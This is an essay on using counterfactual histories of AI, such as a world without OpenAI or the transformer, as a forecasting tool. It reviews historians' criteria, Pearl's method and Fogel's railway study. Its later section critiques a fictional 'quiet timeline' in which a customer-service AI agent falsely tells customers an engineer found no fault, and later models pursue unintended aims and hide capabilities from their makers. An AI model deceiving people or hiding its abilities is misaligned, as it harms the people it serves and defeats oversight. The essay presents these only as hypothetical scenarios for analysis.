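# Counterfactual histories of AI development as a forecasting tool

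## What a counterfactual history of AI is

A counterfactual history of artificial intelligence (AI) is a reasoned account of how the field would have developed if some past event or choice had gone differently. For example, it might describe a world without OpenAI, the company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Someone who thinks OpenAI set the pace of the field will conclude that capable chatbots would have reached the public years later without it, while someone who thinks OpenAI was merely the first to release one will expect another company to have released a very similar product soon after ChatGPT's actual release date.

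The antecedent of a counterfactual history is the change made to the past, such as "nobody founds OpenAI". The consequent is what would have followed, such as "chatbots arrive several years late". A causal claim, called the connecting principle, links the two. In this case it might be that no other organisation had both the money and the will to train very large language models (programs that learn to predict text) so early. The political scientist Lebow (2009) points out in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* that ordinary causal explanations have the same structure. For example, anyone who says that OpenAI caused the chatbot boom assumes that without OpenAI the boom would have come later or not at all.

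The person who expects another company to step in adds a second-order counterfactual, a later event in the altered history that brings it back towards the real course. Lebow finds one in Philip Roth's novel *The Plot Against America*, where Charles Lindbergh wins the 1940 presidential election and a contrived turn near the end returns the country to its real history. Critics found the turn unconvincing. Lebow thinks this hardly matters in a novel, but plausibility matters a great deal in an argument about AI. If Google would have released a comparable chatbot in 2023, removing OpenAI changes little except the names of the companies involved.

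Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI at its founding, told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he created it as a counterweight to Google. According to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that this step, and the later departure of the staff who founded the rival company Anthropic, had accelerated AI against his intention. He then concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI". His account of OpenAI's effect implies that AI would have developed more slowly without it, while his conclusion suggests that AI would have developed about as fast. Perhaps Musk meant that every available choice speeds AI up by some amount. The remarks would then be consistent, but whether a world without OpenAI is slower would depend on how much each choice speeds AI up.

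### What happened, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a program named AlexNet. It was a neural network, so its behaviour came from millions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A network's architecture specifies which calculations it performs, in what order, and how the parts connect. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding announcement of 11 December that such architectures "can twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" depending on the data. The new organisation was a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and it promised to encourage its researchers to publish. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, was one of the three researchers behind AlexNet.

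Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and most large language models now use that architecture. Until then the standard choice for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of the earlier words, so each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer in training computes how much the words in a passage bear on one another, and a chip with thousands of small processors can do this for the whole passage at once.

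GPT-3, a transformer that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a quantity called its training compute. OpenAI had reason to expect the expense to be worthwhile, because its researchers had found a scaling law, a regular relation between training compute and performance. In a common form of the law, a model's error $L$ falls with training compute $T$ as $L = E + aT^{-b}$, where $E$ is the error that no amount of training removes. The exponent $b$ is small. If $b$ is 0.05, using ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by only about 11 per cent, which helps to explain why budgets had to grow so much.

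ChatGPT followed in November 2022, though its underlying model had finished training early that year, according to OpenAI (2022). The month before the launch, the US government had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, from July 2026, attributes China's shortage of cutting-edge chips to American export restrictions.

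By late 2026 the leading AI companies had systems far more capable than the first ChatGPT. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also disclosed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

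### Architecture, compute and laboratories

Counterfactual histories of AI mostly change either the architecture that researchers settled on, the policy that governed their access to computing power, or how the laboratories were founded and structured.

Suppose that nobody had thought of the transformer. How much AI progress would have slowed depends on how well LSTMs would have done in its place, which probably varies with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses partly extrapolated evidence to attribute most of the improvement in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes bring larger gains as compute grows. Without the transformer, AI progress would therefore have been only slightly behind in 2018, when training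 runs were small, and further behind each year after that.

If the transformer had appeared in 2022 instead of 2017, its first users would also have had five more years of chip production to draw on. Computing power that already exists and that a new method could use immediately is called a hardware overhang. Progress in that history might have been slow until 2022 and then very fast. But the size of the overhang is also a counterfactual question, because companies bought many of the real chips to train transformers, and without that demand fewer might have been available.

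With compute policy, the antecedent might be chip controls that begin in 2018, or an international cap on the size of training runs. Most of the disagreement is about what researchers would do when they run short of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they would have no incentive to look for algorithms that pay off only at large scale, and no way to check them. They might instead find ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. That would be a second-order counterfactual, in which researchers' ingenuity makes up for part of the lost compute. Musk expects a different response to the real export controls, with China building its own lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto chips.

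Laboratories are the hardest to remove without ambiguity, because an organisation can fail to exist in many ways. In *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008), a U.S. Army War College guide for intelligence analysts, Noel Hendrickson argues that an antecedent needs a back-story explaining how it came about. For example, a nuclear-armed Iran that stole the technology from a rival would probably behave differently from one that discovered it by accident. "Nobody founds OpenAI" is just as ambiguous. If the funders had kept their billion dollars, Sutskever might have stayed at Google, where he then worked, and strengthened it. If the same people had started an ordinary company instead of a non-profit, they might have trained large models sooner.

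Hendrickson also asks the analyst to decide which events between the antecedent and the consequent would survive. The transformer came from Google, so it would probably still exist. Anthropic came out of OpenAI, so it would not, at least in its present form. The chip controls preceded ChatGPT's launch, so the launch cannot have caused them, though OpenAI's earlier models may have contributed. A smaller antecedent, such as "OpenAI does not release ChatGPT in November 2022", removes much of this guesswork. Lebow, writing for the website Rorotoko, uses the phrase "minimal rewrite" for small, credible changes close in time to the outcome. Preferring such changes is one of several tests for good counterfactuals.

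If OpenAI had not existed, another company might have taken its place. *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*, by the software executive Andrews, argues that OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic all knew that scaling would work years before ChatGPT made it obvious. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so both may have learned this through OpenAI. That leaves Google and DeepMind, which Google owns, and neither released a product like ChatGPT first despite knowing that scaling would work.

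### From the past to a forecast

The forecast that a cap on compute would slow AI and the claim that less compute would have slowed it in the past both assume that compute drives progress and that nothing easily takes its place. Someone who accepts the claim about the past but rejects the forecast needs to explain what has changed since. Perhaps researchers have learned to do more with small training runs, for example. Without such an explanation, accepting the claim about the past commits that person to the forecast, which is why counterfactual histories can be useful to forecasters.

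The point applies beyond AI. Hendrickson treats "if the United States had not abolished the Iraqi army in 2003" and "if Iran had nuclear weapons" as openings of the same kind of sentence, and argues that every strategy presupposes some such claims, since recommending an action means assuming what would follow from it. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) draw on earlier work by Virmajoki to explain that understanding the past and imagining a future both require generalisations. They imagine the atomic bomb arriving in the early 1930s, during the Depression and the rise of dictatorships. The physics is the same, but the likely uses of the weapon are different, and they infer that forecasts of AI need scenarios of the surrounding society as well as of the technology.

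Research on compute considers both how AI could have developed in the past and how it might develop in the future. To judge what a cap on compute might do, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of the innovations in openly available frontier models researchers could have developed under various restrictions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a causal model to project the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In the model, compute affects the time horizon through both the training run and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If growth in compute halves, the model predicts that growth in the time horizon halves too, so a horizon that had been doubling every six months would take twelve months to double.

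Anyone who accepts that result also accepts a counterfactual history in which compute grew half as fast over the past decade and time horizons therefore grew half as fast too. A reader who finds this history implausible, because clever people would have found a way around the shortage, has a reason to doubt the forecast. That doubt applies to the paper's assumption that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments. The paper calls this assumption contestable and notes that it rules out AI systems improving themselves through software alone.

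These are now practical matters. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, September 2026) described a leading developer that wanted the race slowed. Anyone designing a slowdown needs some idea of what would slow AI and by how much.

Errors in a counterfactual about the past can also carry forward into later decisions. According to Lebow, American deterrence of the Soviet Union rested on the belief that Britain and France might have prevented the Second World War if they had stood firm against Hitler in 1936 or 1938. He says nobody tested this claim against the ample historical evidence. When deterrence failed, its supporters concluded that leaders had not applied it forcefully enough, so they never counted the failures as evidence against the claim.

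### Blame and fiction

People also tell counterfactual histories to decide who is at fault. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and others for $150 billion over OpenAI's change from a non-profit laboratory to a commercial giant. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. A forecaster needs to know only how much a founder's actions changed the pace of AI, which can be a little or a lot whether or not the founder broke a promise.

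The wish to blame also influences which histories people tell. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, suggest that hawks on China take comfort in pasts where firmness would have worked, and doves in pasts where accommodation would have. Something similar presumably happens in AI, where both critics and admirers of a laboratory have reason to think it pivotal.

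A novelist can also make an altered world convincing with small, familiar details, and Lebow reports that psychologists suspect this vividness is what makes counterfactuals credible. Roth could end his novel with a contrivance because the altered America had by then served its purpose. An analyst who wants to forecast from the story has to defend every causal step, including those that are dull to read.

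### Only one history

No one can observe how AI would have developed after 2015 without OpenAI. Virmajoki and Laakkonen concede that direct evidence of a counterfactual is impossible by definition, since the events did not happen. Scoblic and his co-authors instead measure how far a change to the past would shift analysts' views of the present and the future. They describe this as settling for a silver standard rather than a gold one. Their method shows what people believe about causes, but not whether those beliefs are correct.

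A single history can leave much about the role of compute undetermined, as two simple models show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* criticises the conventional model, in which capability $C$ is the product of algorithm quality $A$ and training compute $T$, so $C = A \times T$. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Capability is still $A \times T$ while $A$ is smaller than $T$, but once $A$ reaches $T$, further improvements in algorithms leave it at $T^2$.

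As long as compute stays ahead of algorithms, the two models give the same capability in every year. If $T$ is frozen at 100 while $A$ rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, capability in the conventional model rises from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000, but in the alternative it stops at 10,000. The conventional model therefore predicts that AI would keep improving under a permanent freeze on compute, and the alternative predicts that it would stall. Both fit a past in which compute never stopped growing. The paper rejects the conventional model because algorithmic progress has so far favoured large training runs. But researchers find this out by training AI models of different sizes and comparing them, and they could not have learned it by studying the actual sequence of events.

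## How historians and philosophers judge a counterfactual

Historians have long argued about whether imagining a different past is worthwhile. The objections to doing so apply equally to a history of AI without OpenAI or the transformer.

### The dispute over the method

The British historian E. H. Carr thought counterfactuals were parlour games. Levy (2015) explains in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that Carr objected to them because writers choose arbitrarily which moment to change, can only speculate about what would have followed, and tend to reach results that suit their own politics. Richard Evans emphasised the last objection in *Altered Pasts* (2013) and called counterfactuals marginal to historical inquiry. His main target was Niall Ferguson, whose 1997 collection *Virtual History* influenced the tone of many similar books, according to The Irish Times'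 *A strange sense of history*. Wishful thinking is easy to find in the genre. For example, in a review of Evans's book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an 1836 work in which an admirer of Napoleon has him conquer China, Japan and the United States.

Ferguson defends counterfactuals by arguing that people in the past chose between futures they could imagine, so historians must consider those futures to understand the choices. He would therefore admit only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Under this rule, a historian could ask what would have happened if OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT, but only if its staff discussed a delay in writing. The rule would exclude a data centre fire that nobody planned. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, objects that the rule excludes accidents, illnesses and impulsive decisions, which often make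 the most believable changes. He adds that Ferguson breaks the rule himself by arguing that a larger German army might have averted the First World War, although the German chancellor never seriously considered the proposed expansion.

A more general defence goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued in 1905 that asking what would have happened without Bismarck's decision to go to war in 1866 was a way to judge how much the decision mattered. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who can't run an experiment have only two ways to support a causal claim. They can find other real cases that lack the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. A historian of AI can therefore look at other technologies, such as nuclear weapons, or use a counterfactual. Fearon adds that comparing real cases also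 involves a counterfactual assumption, which is that changing the supposed cause would not have changed the other causes.

Even Carr relied on counterfactuals. He wrote that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, and Lebow points out that this implies socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

Levy makes an exception for causes that were sufficient but not necessary. If OpenAI's work was enough to start the chatbot boom, and Google's work would also have been enough, then OpenAI caused the boom even though it would have happened without OpenAI. It can also be a mistake to call something a cause just because it was necessary. OpenAI might never have existed if two of its founders had not met, but their meeting made ChatGPT hardly more likely than thousands of other outcomes. Fearon suggests that a cause should be necessary for the outcome and also make it noticeably more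 likely.

Carr's charge of arbitrariness is harder to dismiss. In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Lebow imagines both better and worse worlds in which the archduke survives 1914. A reviewer for Times Higher Education took the contradiction as a sign that the method is arbitrary. But forecasters also describe several incompatible futures, which is a fault only if they can't tell which are more likely. Defenders of counterfactual history therefore need rules for telling better counterfactuals from worse ones.

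### Six criteria

The best-known rules are the six criteria Tetlock and Belkin proposed in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996): clarity, logical consistency, historical consistency, theoretical consistency, statistical consistency and projectability.

Clarity means specifying what changes and what follows. "Earlier chip controls would have held China back" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which chips, from what date, or how far behind China would have been. A clearer version is that a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China from 2018 would have left the best Chinese model of 2024 two years behind the best American one. The historian also has to decide whether the scenario includes a response to the ban by China's own chip industry. If it doesn't, the claim concerns only the ban's direct effect. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*,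 Virmajoki (2020) considers both kinds of claim useful as long as the writer specifies which one they mean. Levy warns against too much detail, since every added detail makes the scenario less likely.

Logical consistency, or cotenability, requires that the connecting principles fit with one another and with the antecedent. Suppose someone argues that without the transformer, researchers would soon have found another architecture suited to modern chips, because such chips make such discoveries inevitable. If that were true, the transformer would have been inevitable too, contradicting the antecedent. In Lebow's political example, Richard Nixon might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 if he had won the 1960 election. But he might also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if that had brought down Castro, there would have been no missiles to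 bomb.

Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule, means changing as little of the actual past as possible. "Google decides not to publish the transformer paper" changes one decision, whereas "nobody develops graphics chips" also changes video games and much of scientific computing. Levy adds that a change is more credible if it was likely at the time. For example, the plot against Franz Ferdinand was more likely to fail than to succeed, so a counterfactual in which it fails is more credible.

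The rule is hard to apply to questions about compute. No single small event would have halved the growth of computing power for a decade, and anything large enough to do so, such as a long depression, would have affected AI in other ways too. Lebow notes that theories about the structure of international politics have the same problem. He thinks unrealistic changes are still useful for exploring a theory, and compares them to the arbitrary infection rates that epidemiologists give a virus to see which measures would contain it. Forecasters can vary compute arbitrarily too in a model of AI progress, though the result tests the model's logic more than it describes a history that could have happened.

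To be theoretically consistent, a counterfactual must rest on connecting principles that agree with well-established theory. Someone who claims that GPT-3 would have been just as good with a tenth of the compute has to explain why the scaling law would not have applied. There is no comparable law for checking claims about laboratories. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought would produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less troubled by this and proposes mapping the histories that each theory allows. For AI, such a map might show that the theory that compute drives progress and the theory that talent drives it lead to different conclusions about a world without chip controls, but the same conclusions about a world without ChatGPT.

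Statistical consistency is the same test applied to observed frequencies. A claim that a rival would have matched OpenAI within six months, for example, should fit how long rivals have usually taken to match a new model. The psychologist Robyn Dawes would accept a counterfactual only if it rests on statistics of this kind. Levy finds that too strict, and asks what statistics could settle whether a President Al Gore would have invaded Iraq. He contrasts this with sport, where analysts have enough past games to estimate a team's chance of winning at any moment in a match.

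A story can pass these tests at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and that his later music weakens romanticism and then nationalism, so that Europe avoids both world wars. He counts at least five steps, and if each had an even chance, the whole sequence would have about a 3 per cent chance. The same problem arises in a story where, without OpenAI, Google keeps its lead, stops publishing its research, buys fewer chips and gives the US government less reason to control chip exports. Even if each of these four steps has a 70 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of reaching the last one by this route is only 24 per cent.

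People in the altered history may also foresee a change and act to prevent it. Lebow argues that if the archduke had survived, Russia's growing power would have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this shift and probably started a war before it happened. A laboratory that expected a cap on compute could similarly rush to finish its largest training run before the cap took effect.

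### Predictions that can be checked

Projectability requires that the connecting principle also yield correct predictions about other cases. Tetlock and Belkin write that without testable implications, counterfactuals leave us "marooned in hypothetical worlds of our own subjective making". The requirement is meant to exclude generalisations that are true only by accident, such as Virmajoki's example that he owns only Adidas shirts, which would stop being true if somebody gave him a shirt of another brand.

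Someone might argue that without OpenAI, Google would have kept its chatbots private for years, because large companies avoid products that threaten their main business. If large companies do behave this way, those in other industries should usually have been late with products that competed with their own best sellers, and Google should have moved faster with AI products that didn't threaten its search engine. A researcher could check both predictions. If Google turned out to be just as slow with the unthreatening products, its caution would need another explanation, and the argument about a world without OpenAI would lose its support.

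A claim about architecture is easier to test. Suppose someone claims that LSTMs would have fallen further behind transformers as training runs grew, because LSTMs make poor use of extra compute. Researchers can train both architectures at increasing sizes today and check whether the gap widens.

Virmajoki doubts that such tests can settle much. A prediction always depends on extra assumptions, so if it fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong instead of the principle. A modern LSTM, for instance, might do well only because its designers borrowed tricks that researchers developed for transformers. He also points out that historical processes are slow and that people need to prepare for the future before the results are in. This delay is a much smaller problem for claims about architectures, since a training run may take only weeks, but it applies in full to claims about governments and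 companies.

Passing the test supports the principle, but the rest of the story can still be wrong. Even if LSTMs do make poor use of extra compute, researchers in 2019 might have noticed the problem and invented a third architecture. Levy advises looking for many different predictions, because a principle that succeeds in varied cases is less likely to have succeeded by chance.

### The closest possible world

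In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis defined when a counterfactual is true using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On his account, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but without C.

But similarity can be misleading. Among worlds where OpenAI did not release ChatGPT in November 2022, the one most similar to ours might seem to be one in which another company releases a nearly identical chatbot the following week, since everything afterwards could then go on much as it really did. The claim that the chatbot boom would have started later without ChatGPT's release would then be false, and so would almost any claim that a single event changed history. The philosopher Kit Fine raised this problem in 1975, using the example of Nixon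 pressing the nuclear button. Most people would say that pressing it would have led to war, yet a world in which the button fails to work is much more like the actual world than one with a nuclear war.

Lewis replied in 1979 that some similarities matter more than others. The closest world matches the actual one until shortly before the antecedent, departs from it through a small "miracle", and then follows the usual laws of nature. Rough similarity to the actual world after that counts for little or nothing. Another company might still have released a chatbot the following week, but a historian who claims this needs evidence that the company was ready to.

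Anyone building a counterfactual must also decide how its antecedent, the imagined change, comes about. Hendrickson, in his guide for intelligence analysts, asks for a back-story that explains the change. Virmajoki recommends simply making the change and leaving everything else as it was, for example by imagining the same breakfast without the oatmeal.

Removing only ChatGPT's release from the history shows how much the release itself contributed to the boom. But someone who wants to know what would probably have happened without it needs to explain why ChatGPT wasn't released.

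### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method for calculating the answer to a counterfactual question. The method requires a causal model, with an equation that gives each quantity in terms of its causes. Its three steps are to infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the antecedent, and recompute everything that depends on it.

In the conventional model of AI progress, capability is algorithm quality times training compute. If growth is measured in powers of ten, the product becomes a sum, $c = a + t$, where $c$ is the growth in capability, $a$ the improvement in algorithms and $t$ the growth in compute. Suppose that at one laboratory $a = 0.5t + u$, because researchers need compute to test their ideas but also rely on their own ingenuity, $u$. The laboratory's compute actually grew 10,000-fold ($t = 4$) and its algorithms improved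 1,000-fold ($a = 3$), so its capability grew ten-million-fold ($c = 7$). How much would capability have grown if compute had grown only 100-fold?

1. Infer the background conditions. Since $3 = 0.5 \times 4 + u$, the researchers' ingenuity was $u = 1$.
2. Change the antecedent. Set $t = 2$ and leave $u$ at 1.
3. Recompute. Algorithms improve by $a = 0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$, so $c = 2 + 2 = 4$, and capability grows 10,000-fold.

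The first step uses information that an ordinary forecaster would not have. A forecaster who knew only that a laboratory's compute would grow 100-fold might assume average ingenuity. If the average were $u = 0$, the forecast would be $c = 3$, or 1,000-fold growth. The historian knows that these researchers did better than average and assumes they would also have done so with less compute.

The answer still depends on which equations we use, and more than one set fits the actual history. If algorithms had improved through ingenuity alone, then $a = u = 3$, and capability would have grown 100,000-fold with the smaller supply of compute.

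Changing $t$ directly also leaves out why compute might have grown more slowly. Perhaps investors would have provided less money, and then the laboratory would probably have hired fewer researchers too. Reasoning back from an altered event to its causes is called backtracking. The cognitive scientists Lucas and Kemp extended Pearl's approach to include it, and found that their model matched people's judgements better than several alternatives did.

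### America without railways

The most famous numerical counterfactual comes from the economic historian Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians had considered railways indispensable to American growth. Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without them, with farmers taking crops by wagon to the nearest river or canal and sending them on by boat.

He measured the difference by what he called the social saving, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railways. If $Q$ tons of wheat travel by rail at $r$ dollars a ton, and would cost $w$ dollars a ton to move by wagon and boat, the social saving is $Q(w - r)$. For example, if wagon and boat cost one dollar more per ton, the social saving on 10 million tons is 10 million dollars.

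Boats often charged less than railways, so Fogel added costs that their rates left out, such as lost cargo, extra loading and the large stocks that merchants would have needed while the canals were frozen. For farm products travelling between regions, the social saving was about $73 million, or 0.6 per cent of gross national product (GNP). Including shorter trips within regions raised the figure to about 2.7 per cent, which was less than a year's economic growth at the time. Fogel thought that about 5,000 miles of new canals and better roads would have reduced the loss.

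Fogel also suggested that without railways, Americans would have had a reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention strong enough to predict this would probably also predict the railways. Fearon replies that an event can have effects even if it was bound to happen, so we can still ask what would have followed without it. The relevant question is whether removing the railways would have changed something else that affected growth. Levy suggests that laws or political pressure might have blocked railways but not cars, which would make Fogel's suggestion consistent. The 2.7 per cent figure doesn't depend on that suggestion, because it assumes only wagons and boats.

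A more serious objection to the figure is that Fogel held too much else fixed. He assumed that farmers would have sent the same crops between the same places. This overstates the loss, because farmers could have moved closer to the rivers or grown something else if transport had been more expensive. But he also assumed that boats could have carried far more traffic without raising their rates, and he left out factories that grew large because the railways gave them a national market. Both of these choices may understate the loss.

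The same difficulty arises in estimating what the transformer contributed to AI. One could calculate how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a modern model, and treat the cost of that extra compute as the transformer's social saving. But this assumes that someone would have trained an equally good model anyway. If the cost had been ten or a hundred times higher, investors might have refused to pay it, and chip-makers might never have built enough chips.

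## Written histories of AI without its leading labs or founders

Fogel removed one technology from American history and changed little else. An alternate history of AI that appeared online in October 2025 changes much more. In it, nobody outside science fiction takes seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that such a system could kill everyone, never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis or to Sam Altman. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

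The author was answering people who blame Yudkowsky and his sympathisers for starting the AI race and tend to assume the world would have had more time without them. The author thinks the founders of these laboratories also brought a concern for safety into the field, and that without them AI would have come later but more dangerously.

### The quiet timeline

In this history AlexNet still succeeds in 2012, but companies take years longer to buy graphics chips in large numbers. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research. Transformers still come out of work on machine translation and spread because they run well on many chips at once, but nobody tries to make them ever larger. In 2021 cloud companies quietly start selling access to models a little weaker than GPT-3. They spend almost nothing on making the models polite or safe because they consider that the customer's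 responsibility.

By 2023 businesses are renting these models for customer support and sales, while hobbyists experiment with smaller ones that the big companies give away. The hobbyists are the first to train much larger models, using stolen data, and they see a big improvement. They can't afford to go further, so the big companies take up the idea over the next two years. In 2025 the largest models reach the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about three years later than in reality.

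Accidents follow, but none is bad enough to slow anyone down. For example, a telephone company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises and buys monitoring software. By 2026 chip-makers are expanding production to meet demand, and a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more.

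In 2027 companies spend billions of dollars on training and keep the results for internal use. Outsiders believe progress has stalled, but the models are far better than people at many tasks. They also pursue aims their makers did not intend and sometimes hide what they can do, and nobody is looking for this. By 2028 AI runs much of finance, logistics and infrastructure. The author judges that by then this world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress in the real world, and that this world's concern for safety probably comes too late.

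The author concedes that none of this is evidence, and offers it as a caution against the equally fictitious assumption that AI development would have been slower and safer without the labs. That is a reasonable use for a story, which can offer an alternative to the assumption but can't establish which of the two is more likely.

### Whether founders matter

One reader expected a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone in their place to look much like the real one by 2025. Other people and companies would lead, AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind, and fewer researchers would work on safety. The reader argued that many people already wanted to build thinking machines. Philosophy students learned about the Turing test, the chess computer Deep Blue was famous, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil predicted when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky helped connect founders with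 investors, but many others were looking for similar opportunities and would have found them a little later.

The author replied that this argument treats technology as predetermined, and questioned whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field with the aims they had. The author added that solar power languished for a couple of decades when it lacked excitement and market pressure. Companies whose founders worried about safety from the start have also turned out very differently from the others.

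The histories rest on different connecting principles: either somebody had to believe in AGI before anyone would spend heavily on large language models, or cheap chips and the hope of profit were enough. The solar example only partly supports the author's argument, because solar electricity was expensive in those decades and companies had a commercial reason to neglect it. Even small language models, by contrast, improved translation and search, so companies would have had a reason to build slightly larger ones. A founder's conviction seems most likely to have mattered in the jump to something like GPT-3, which cost a great deal before anyone had a product to sell.

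The reader removes two thinkers, while the author removes those thinkers and three laboratories. Both could be right, because a world without Yudkowsky might be only six months behind if someone still founds DeepMind and OpenAI.

In a 2023 discussion of how far Yudkowsky's circle had brought AGI forward, one participant estimated about five years. Another gave only a 3 per cent chance to more than ten, and a third had thought the usual estimate was between ten and forty. Nobody offered data for these figures, but one participant explained why a head start might bring AGI forward by less than its full length. If the early believers began seriously pursuing AGI ten years before anyone else would have, video games would still have paid for better graphics chips during those years. The late starters would have begun with faster chips (a "hardware overhang") and might have finished less than four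 years behind. This argument holds if most progress came from trying many things on faster chips. If it came from a long chain of ideas, each dependent on the one before, the late starters would still have had to work through the chain, and much more of the ten-year delay would remain.

### Which steps follow from the premise

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, a history is better when it makes one small change and derives the rest. If the only change in the quiet timeline is that Yudkowsky never influences Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, the other main steps relate to that change as follows.

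| Step | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| Nobody founds DeepMind | Uncertain, since Hassabis might have founded it anyway |
| Nobody founds OpenAI or Anthropic | Probably, if DeepMind is missing: OpenAI was a response to Google's lead, and Anthropic came out of OpenAI |
| Hinton and Russell never worry | No, they could have reached the worry themselves |
| Companies are slow to buy chips after AlexNet | Only in part, since AlexNet came from a university |
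| Companies are slow to enlarge language models | Only if belief in AGI was necessary |
| Hobbyists discover the value of scale | No, this is a second-order counterfactual |
| ASML licenses its technology | No |
| No government restricts chip sales | Plausibly, if governments overlook AI |
| Companies keep billions in spending out of sight | No |
| Models deceive their makers unnoticed | Only with a separate claim about how trained models behave |

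So at least four of the ten steps are separate changes, and several others need help from further assumptions.

The clearest addition in the quiet timeline involves ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips. In that timeline, production problems during the pandemic and pressure from European competition regulators lead ASML to license its lithography technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others. The real pandemic also left carmakers short of chips, but no such deals followed, and removing DeepMind and OpenAI gives the regulators no new reason to act.

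The step matters because the sharp ending depends on cheap computing. Training a model the size of GPT-4 for $5 million instead of $100 million requires a twentyfold fall in cost. If the cost of computation halves every two years, it falls only three- or fourfold in the three or four years between the real GPT-4 and the imagined one. Better algorithms might make up the difference, but a world less interested in language models would probably produce fewer such algorithms. The licences would then have to account for much of the fall in cost.

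The story is also inconsistent. By 2026 chip-makers are selling every graphics chip they can produce and gamers can't find any, yet only a few financial analysts notice the new data centres. Nvidia is a listed company and would have to report the revenue. The author also has training datasets grow from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) to quintillions within months. Training takes roughly six operations per adjustable number in the model for each token, so training a model with a trillion such numbers on a quintillion tokens would take about 6 × 10³⁰ operations. That is 600,000 times the figure of 10²⁵ that the author gives for 2025. The story would work without the growth in datasets, but the secrecy is harder to remove because the lack of scrutiny is what lets the danger grow.

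The strongest claim is that fewer people would have worked on the dangers of AGI if nobody had taken it seriously. Both the author and the critical reader accept this, and it doesn't depend on the licences or the hobbyists. The claim that progress would have been faster once it began depends on many more assumptions.

### The same technology at another time

Virmajoki and Laakkonen give a more general reason to think a late arrival could be dangerous. They imagine an atomic bomb in the early 1930s and compare that date with the real sequence of events. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934, and the British War Office turned down his offer to keep it secret. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and the first test took place in July 1945, near the end of the Second World War. The bomb then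 became the centre of a contest between two blocs.

They suggest that if it had come a decade earlier, Germany or Japan might have used it for conquest, or fear of it might have forced governments into a new kind of diplomacy. They do not choose between these outcomes, because their point is that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives. They also ask what would follow if a major AI breakthrough came during a global economic crisis, or if a single company controlled the technology.

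However, the United States paid for the bomb because of the war, and it is unclear which government would have paid for it during the Depression. A historian who moves the bomb to 1932 also has to move some of the money and urgency. The quiet timeline has a similar problem because it delays AI but also changes the chip industry, the regulators and the public debate. If the result is worse than the real world, the delay may not be the reason. A cleaner test of timing would keep the real laboratories and chip controls and change only when language models became useful.

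### A world without ChatGPT

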